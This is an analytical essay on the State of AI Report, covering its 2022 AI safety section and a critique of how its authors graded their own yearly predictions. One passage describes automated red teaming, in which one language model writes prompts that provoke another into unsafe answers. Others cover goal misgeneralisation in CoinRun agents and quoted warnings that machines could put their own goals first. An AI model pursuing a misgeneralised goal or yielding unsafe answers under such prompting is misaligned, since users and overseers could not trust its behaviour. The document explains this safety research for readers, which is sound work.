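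The 2022 figure is harder to interpret. In the launch post, Benaich and Hogarth place the 300 researchers "at large AI labs" and compare them with the "under 100" of the year before, which suggests that the number at least tripled. On the slide itself, they write only that an estimated 300 researchers work full-time on AI safety. The points below that estimate are mostly about non-profit centres, courses and scholarships, so the number probably covers the whole field. If so, it includes groups that the earlier count seems to have left out. In 2021 they listed Redwood Research, with ten people, and Christiano's Alignment Research Center among "smaller organisations", separately from the seven leading ones.

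The two counts also covered different kinds of work. The 2021 count covered only alignment and excluded safety research on nearer-term problems. The 2022 definition includes any work on catastrophic risk, and the slide names the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies policy. The field almost certainly grew that year, since more than 750 people took an online course on the subject and new research groups opened. But because the counts measure different things, nobody can work out a growth rate from them.

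The 2022 slide also describes the wider field of AI research as "orders of magnitude" larger than AI safety research. The only multiple marked on its chart is 30, which is about one and a half orders of magnitude. That gap was large enough to support the argument without exaggeration.

### The 2022 section

The 2022 deck defines AI safety as a field concerned with "the catastrophic risks which future AI could pose to humanity". Hogarth and Benaich wrote the section with help from Rajkumar, their new research assistant. Of the twelve slides after the section's title page, they use five to argue that the problem is serious and neglected, six to explain research, and the last to cover a new company.

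Hogarth and Benaich first admit that many of the concerns "still appear speculative", then quote three pioneers of computing. Alan Turing expected in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control. I.J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Marvin Minsky warned in 1984 that a small, careless design error could lead such machines to put their own goals first. The quotations show that serious people have long held this worry, though not that they were right. The next slide quotes the British government's 2021 AI strategy, which promised to take the long-term risk from non-aligned human-level AI seriously. Eight months after the deck came out, the government put Hogarth in charge of its AI taskforce.

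The slide on researchers' opinions has the headline "AI researchers increasingly believe that AI safety is a serious concern". In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 69% wanted safety to have higher priority. The figure in the previous edition was 68%, so any change since 2016 had already happened a year earlier. In a separate survey of researchers who work on language, nearly 40% thought that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. According to a note, the percentages leave out everyone who did not take a side, so the share is larger than it would be among all respondents.

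Hogarth and Benaich report that philanthropy and venture capital for safety together came to less than DeepMind had spent on its operations in 2018. Much of the money came from Moskovitz and from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt a month later, so the heading "Funding secured" was soon out of date. Hogarth and Benaich counted Anthropic's fundraising as money for safety and that of Cohere, Adept and four others as money for capabilities, although Anthropic also trained large language models. Counting Anthropic under capabilities would have widened the gap and strengthened their argument, but their choice presented a company that Hogarth partly owned as a contribution to safety.

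### The methods it explained

The research slides begin with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes several answers to the same request, and people rank them. A second model learns from the rankings to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions better. The training took 20,000 hours of human feedback but less than 2% of the computation used for GPT-3, and users on average preferred the result. OpenAI planned to base its long-term alignment work on this method. The slide does not mention that people can reward only what they recognise as good, and that a very capable system may produce work they cannot judge.

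A ranking also shows only that one summary is better than another, not why. Researchers at New York University had people write comments instead and used them to improve GPT-3's summaries. With only 100 samples of feedback, they reached what they judged to be human level. In a simpler test, removing offensive words from sentences, only the largest versions of GPT-3 could make good use of the comments. The experiment was small and its tasks were narrow, but Benaich and Hogarth later picked it out on their page for the edition because it raises the question of how much developers lose when they reduce detailed criticism to a score.

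The report next describes "red teaming", or attacking a model on purpose to find its faults. DeepMind automated this by having one language model write prompts that might provoke another into unsafe answers, while a third program flagged the failures. This lets developers test far more cases than people could write by hand. But it finds only the failures that the third program can recognise, and Hogarth and Benaich leave the search for dangers such as power-seeking to future versions of the method.

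Another slide covers research into what happens inside a model. Researchers at Anthropic studied small transformers and found components they called induction heads. When a sequence from earlier in a text begins to repeat, these components help the model complete it. They form quite suddenly during training, at about the time the model becomes able to learn from examples in its prompt. The researchers hypothesized that induction heads also account for most of this ability in large models.

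The slide on goal misgeneralisation is the clearest illustration of why alignment might be hard. Researchers trained software agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player crosses obstacles to reach a coin at the end of each level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and ran to the end. In training, "get the coin" and "reach the end" had produced the same behaviour, so the researchers could not tell from success there which goal an agent had learned. Hogarth and Benaich call this the first demonstration of the problem in practice. In 2018 they had described a milder form of it, writing that an image-recognition model might choose the right label for the wrong reason.

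The sixth research slide describes Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games in which researchers labelled every possible action for how moral it was. Ordinary games often reward theft or murder, so an agent trained on them may learn to steal or kill. The researchers used a language model with some moral knowledge to steer the agent's choices, and the agent behaved immorally much less often.

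The section ends with Conjecture, a London start-up that worked mainly on alignment. It assumed that human-level AI would arrive within five years and would be catastrophic if development continued on its current path. Its leader, Connor Leahy, had co-founded EleutherAI, which made its models freely available, but Conjecture had published a policy on keeping dangerous findings secret.

### What the definition left out

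Hogarth and Benaich's decks support a reasonable case for their narrow definition of safety, though the two men do not make that case themselves. By 2020 courts, lawmakers and campaigners were acting on facial recognition and biased algorithms. Very few people worked on catastrophic risk, and their work would have filled only a slide or two in a section on every kind of harm. The research was also immediately useful, since companies were already applying human feedback to products.

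The drawback is that none of the twelve slides deals with surveillance, wrongful arrest or discrimination, which many readers would expect to find under "safety". Some of this material is elsewhere in the deck. The Politics section, for example, covers the European Union's proposed bans on social scoring and some uses of live biometric identification. But in the launch post, Benaich and Hogarth wrote of "300 safety researchers" without explaining that they meant catastrophic risk. A newcomer could have concluded that only 300 people at the big laboratories were trying to prevent AI from doing harm, but that number leaves out anyone there who worked on bias or privacy.

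## The yearly predictions and how the authors graded them

Benaich and Hogarth ended each edition with six to nine predictions for the next twelve months. In the following edition, they graded each one "Yes", "Sort of" or "No" and gave a line of evidence. The report's website now calls these grades hits, partials and misses. Nobody outside the report took part in the grading. The State of AI Report team admits this in its 2026 audit of the forecasts and tells readers to treat the partials "with appropriate suspicion", though several of the hits deserve more suspicion than the partials.

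### The published record

| Edition | Predictions | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict hit rate | Half-credit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| All five | 39 | 21 | 4 | 14 | 54% | 59% |

The strict rate counts only hits, while the half-credit rate also counts each partial as half a hit. Benaich graded the 2022 predictions without Hogarth, who had left by the time the 2023 edition came out. Each edition has so few predictions that a single grade changes that year's strict rate by 11 to 17 percentage points, so the differences between years mean little.

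The 2026 audit also covers the three editions that followed. Across all 69 graded predictions, the strict rate is 48% and the half-credit rate is 57%. The website's State of AI Report predictions page has an older count of 59 predictions and lists a hit rate of 53%, or "66% with partial credit". The 66% figure counts every partial as a full hit. The audit counts partials as half a hit, which gives 59% for the same 59 predictions.

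The audit also breaks the older count down by topic. With half credit, predictions about industry scored 75%, those about research 63%, and those about geopolitics and investment 38% each. Benaich and Hogarth are both investors, so one might have expected them to do best on investment. However, geopolitics and investment had only four predictions each, and the table leaves out two of the 59 predictions.

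### Good calls and plain misses

On 1 October 2020, Hogarth and Benaich predicted that NVIDIA would not complete its purchase of Arm, the British chip designer, which the companies had announced less than three weeks earlier. Fortune (2020) had already warned that regulators might object and that China's approval could be especially hard to get. Still, most announced takeovers go through, whereas this one collapsed in February 2022.

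Hogarth and Benaich were right about the outcome, but they graded the prediction before anyone knew it. In October 2021 they marked it "Yes" on the grounds that the deal had missed its deadline, which was still five months away. Arm had expected the sale to take about 18 months, until March 2022, so even a smooth deal would probably have been unfinished when the prediction's twelve months ran out.

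By August 2021, doubt that NVIDIA would complete its purchase of Arm was common. When the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will NVIDIA acquire Arm by March 31, 2022?* (2020) closed that month, 141 forecasters put the chance at 21%. The question had opened almost three months after the 2020 edition appeared, so it can't show how unusual Hogarth and Benaich's prediction was when they made it.

Their other celebrated forecast from 2020 was that attention-based networks, which include transformers, would move from language to computer vision and achieve the best results there. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* describes this as probably the most consequential forecast of the series, "made before Vision Transformers published". Google's researchers did release their Vision Transformer paper after the report, later that October. But researchers were already applying transformers to images.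 Slide 29 of the 2020 report shows GPT-2, a transformer trained on text, completing pictures that researchers had fed to it as a sequence of pixels. There, Hogarth and Benaich describe the transformer as more powerful than convolutions, the standard method in vision at the time.

Hogarth and Benaich were therefore extending a trend they had just described. It was still a forecast, because filling in the missing half of a picture does not show that a model can beat every other system at image recognition. Google's model later reached 90.45% on ImageNet. The 2021 scorecard ranks Vision Transformers first, though two slides later they report that CoAtNet had overtaken them with 90.88%. CoAtNet combines attention with convolutions, so the prediction holds either way.

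Hogarth and Benaich's most clearly correct prediction that year was that a leading AI drug discovery company, such as Recursion or Exscientia, would either go public or sell for more than $1 billion. Both went public within the twelve months, Exscientia on the last day.

Some of the misses were just as clear. In 2021 Hogarth and Benaich predicted that ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, would reach a market value of $500 billion. A year later it was worth about $165 billion. They also expected JAX, a Google programming framework, to grow from 1% to 5% of new AI code repositories, but it stayed below 1%. Two predictions about chip start-ups also failed to come true in time. In 2021 they predicted that a big company would buy at least one of Graphcore, Cerebras, SambaNova, Groq and Mythic, and in 2022 that a prominent chip start-up would close or sell for less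 than half its last valuation.

The State of AI Report team argues in the audit that its incorrect predictions have mostly been wrong about timing rather than direction. That is plausible for chips, which became central to the rivalry between the United States and China, as Benaich and Hogarth predicted in 2018. It is a weaker defense of a prediction about a share price, because most of the difficulty there is getting the timing right.

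### Four hits that do not match their wording

In 2021 Hogarth and Benaich predicted that a small model combining transformers and convolutions would match CoAtNet-7, then the best system on ImageNet, with a tenth of its parameters. CoAtNet-7 had 2.44 billion parameters, so the limit was 244 million. They graded the prediction "Yes", citing Google's MaxViT, which had 475 million, about a fifth of CoAtNet-7's total. MaxViT's accuracy was 89.53% against CoAtNet-7's 90.88%, so it made about 15% more errors. It missed both the size and the accuracy they had specified, and the scorecard's own phrase, "almost matched", fits a partial grade better than a "Yes".

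Hogarth and Benaich also predicted in 2021 that transformers would replace an older design, the recurrent network, in building world models. A world model is a system's learned simulation of its surroundings, in which it can try out actions before taking them. They expected agents trained with these models by reinforcement learning (RL), or trial and error with rewards, to beat people in "large and rich" games. Their main evidence was DeepMind's Gato, though they noted on the scorecard that it was "not trained with RL". They also cited IRIS, a transformer from the University of Geneva that "solves tasks" in Atari video games.

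IRIS is the better example, but solving tasks is easier than beating people, and Atari games are small and simple. The prediction was also about what would come next, and *State of AI Report 2021* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2021) had already described DreamerV2, a system that learned a model of Atari games and did well on a benchmark of 55 tasks.

In the 2020 edition, Hogarth and Benaich predicted that the race to build larger language models would lead to the first model with 10 trillion parameters, about 57 times the size of GPT-3, the largest on that edition's chart. A year later they graded the prediction "Yes" because Microsoft had demonstrated that it could train models with up to 32 trillion parameters. They conceded that it was unclear whether such models would learn anything better than existing ones did. Microsoft had shown what its software could handle, which is different from producing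 a finished language model of that size.

The 2021 scorecard also reworded this prediction to refer to the first "dense" model with 10 trillion parameters, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every input. This made the prediction harder to meet because it excluded sparse models, which use only some of their parameters each time and so need less computation at a given size. The change therefore doesn't look like an attempt to improve the grade. The audit says the original wording "is never edited after publication". That is true of the original slide, but anyone who reads only the scorecard sees a different prediction.

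The fourth case comes from the first edition, *State of AI* (2018), in which Benaich and Hogarth predicted that a major research institution would "go dark", withholding important work "due to geopolitical concerns". They counted it as a hit because of decisions by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on AI alignment, and by OpenAI. MIRI announced in November 2018 that it would keep most new research private by default, because it feared that its results might help others build dangerous AI sooner and wanted its staff to think without worrying about what they could publish. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because people might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam.

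Neither organisation said it was keeping results from a rival country, which is what the prediction was about, though OpenAI's reasons had some connection to international politics because foreign governments also spread fake news. OpenAI also continued to share its work. It published a paper on GPT-2 along with a smaller version of the model, and released the full model that November.

Counting these four as misses leaves 17 hits in 39 predictions, a strict rate of 44%. Counting them as partials gives the same strict rate and lowers the half-credit rate from 59% to 54%.

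The four are the clearest cases of loose grading, but there are others. In 2022 Hogarth and Benaich predicted that a leading language model would train on ten times as much data as DeepMind's Chinchilla. Benaich marked this "Yes" because GPT-4 had reportedly used 13 trillion tokens, just over nine times as many as Chinchilla. He acknowledged that nobody outside OpenAI knew for sure. For a prediction that new audio tools would attract 100,000 developers, he cited two companies that claimed a million users each, though most users of an audio tool are probably not developers.

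Other grades were strict. Benaich gave only a partial to the 2022 prediction that NVIDIA would announce a strategic relationship with a company trying to build human-level AI, because NVIDIA had invested in several such companies instead of one, even though an ordinary reading would count that as a hit.

Hogarth and Benaich sometimes supported a correct grade with poor evidence. The 2022 scorecard cites three papers "in mathematics and material science" as evidence of the predicted DeepMind breakthrough in the physical sciences, but mathematics is not a physical science. A few slides later, they describe a DeepMind system that controlled superheated plasma in an experimental fusion reactor in Lausanne, which would have been a much better example.

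### Better late than never

In the 2022 edition, Hogarth and Benaich revisited six older predictions on a slide headed "better late than never!" They regraded four misses as hits and one as a partial. The sixth, the Arm prediction, was already a hit. Accepting the new grades would raise the total to 25 hits in 39, or 64%, and the rate with partials counted as half to 71%.

One of the upgraded predictions, from 2018, was that a government in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, would block an American or Chinese technology company from buying a leading machine learning company. Hogarth and Benaich cited Britain, "amongst others", as having blocked NVIDIA's purchase of Arm. Britain was investigating the deal but had not ruled on it when NVIDIA and the seller, the Japanese company SoftBank, gave up, citing regulatory challenges. Pressure from governments clearly helped to end the sale,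 but "blocked" is an exaggeration. Calling Arm a leading machine learning company is also a stretch, because it designs chips of every kind. The deal collapsed more than two and a half years after the prediction's deadline, and Hogarth and Benaich had already counted the collapse as a hit for their 2020 prediction.

Another upgrade is even harder to justify. In 2019 they predicted that at least one major AI company would substantially change its governance. In 2020 they graded this "Nope, business as usual," but two years later they changed the grade to "Yes" because Anthropic had set itself up as a public benefit corporation. Anthropic was a new company choosing its legal form, so this was not a change in governance, and it was not a major company at the time. They reported a better example in their own 2021 edition, which was Google taking over ethics oversight at DeepMind. That also came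 late, but it was a change at a large laboratory.

The upgrade for the prediction about European and Chinese defence start-ups has a similar problem. The original forecast was that a "wave" of companies would together raise more than $100 million within a year. The evidence was one German company, Helsing, which had raised $100 million in 2022. The authors also gave a new partial grade to the prediction of a Facebook breakthrough in augmented and virtual reality. They based it on a 3D software tool that, according to the same evidence, nobody had yet applied to either.

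Only the fourth upgrade is convincing. In 2018 Benaich and Hogarth had predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. To justify the upgrade, they cited the American CHIPS Act of 2022, which bars companies that take its subsidies from expanding in China for ten years. They could instead have cited the American export rules that cut Huawei off from TSMC in May 2020, but even those came almost a year too late. Counting only this upgrade would give 22 hits, or 56%.

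The website's totals include none of the upgrades, and its stated standards would rule them out. On the page for the 2018 edition, Benaich and Hogarth warn that a later event "resembling the topic would not necessarily meet the original prediction". The State of AI Report team writes in the audit that a one-year limit should count against forecasts that come true too late.

### Evidence from their own portfolios

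Hogarth's stakes in Chorus.ai and ComplyAdvantage made no difference to the 2020 grade for language start-ups. The grade's bigger weakness is that its evidence measures only money. In 2019, Benaich and Hogarth predicted a wave of new start-ups applying recent research breakthroughs. On the scorecard, this became "new natural language processing companies", and the evidence doesn't include when the companies started or what technology they used.

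One prediction's "Yes" grade depends entirely on Anthropic. In 2022 Hogarth and Benaich predicted that investors and donors would put more than $100 million into "dedicated AI Alignment organisations" within a year. Benaich marked this "Yes" because Anthropic had raised up to $4 billion in September 2023. *The Calls We Got Right* instead cites the $450 million Anthropic raised in May 2023. Either sum exceeds $100 million, so the grade depends on whether Anthropic was a dedicated alignment organisation.

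The 2022 deck is inconsistent about whether Anthropic's money counts as spending on safety. Hogarth and Benaich count it on the funding slide. Seven slides later, they call Conjecture the first well-funded start-up to focus purely on alignment, and mention Anthropic as one of several laboratories aiming at human-level AI that were taking alignment more seriously. By that second description, Anthropic's money would not count. Hogarth had declared his stake in Anthropic when he and Benaich made the prediction, but he had left the report before Benaich graded it. There is no sign that the stake decided the grade, although a neutral judge would probably have asked for another example.

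The authors' investments may also have influenced what they chose to predict. Their 2021 list of chip start-ups that a larger company might buy began with Graphcore, in which Benaich had declared a holding a year earlier. The 2021 conflict-of-interest slide lists only Hogarth's investments.

### What a hit rate cannot measure

Hogarth and Benaich never said how likely they thought each prediction was, so nobody can test their calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A strict rate of 54% would be excellent if each event had a one-in-five chance, but poor if each was nearly certain. The website's predictions page nevertheless presents the scorecard as a way for the team to "check our own calibration over time".

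In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a forecasting project on Metaculus, a prediction website (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Forecasters gave a range of possible values for measures of AI progress, with a probability for each part of the range. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers, so an analyst could check where each true value fell within the predicted range. If forecasters are unbiased, the true values should be spread evenly, with about a tenth of them in each tenth of the probability. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that they were spread evenly overall, but that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power. A list of yes-or-no predictions without odds can't be checked for this kind of bias.

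One of the two points the State of AI Report team makes in its defence is that it publishes every verdict with its reasons, so that readers can dispute them. This is a strength. Hogarth and Benaich printed MaxViT's lower score beside the target and explained how Gato had been trained, so a reader can reject those two grades with little more than the scorecard.

The team also argues that most of the predictions were for unlikely events, so a coin flip is the wrong comparison. It adds that predicting "nothing unusual happens" would "score well and say nothing". Some predictions did name improbable events, such as the rise in ASML's value. Others were close to the kind that the team dismisses. In 2018 Benaich and Hogarth predicted that deep learning would continue to dominate the discussion. In 2019 they predicted that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles that year,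 and they counted this as correct when the highest figure on their scorecard was 1.45 million. The predictions had no stated odds, so nobody can check whether most of them were for unlikely events.

The one outside benchmark covers a single year. Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020) asked forecasters how many of the eight predictions Hogarth and Benaich would mark as correct. The median forecast from 31 participants was four, and the answer was five. The participants had some help because the question stayed open until the end of December 2020, by which time both the Vision Transformer and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had appeared. They were also predicting the grades rather than the events, so they could allow for generous marking. Without the "Yes" for the 10-trillion-parameter model, the score would have been four.
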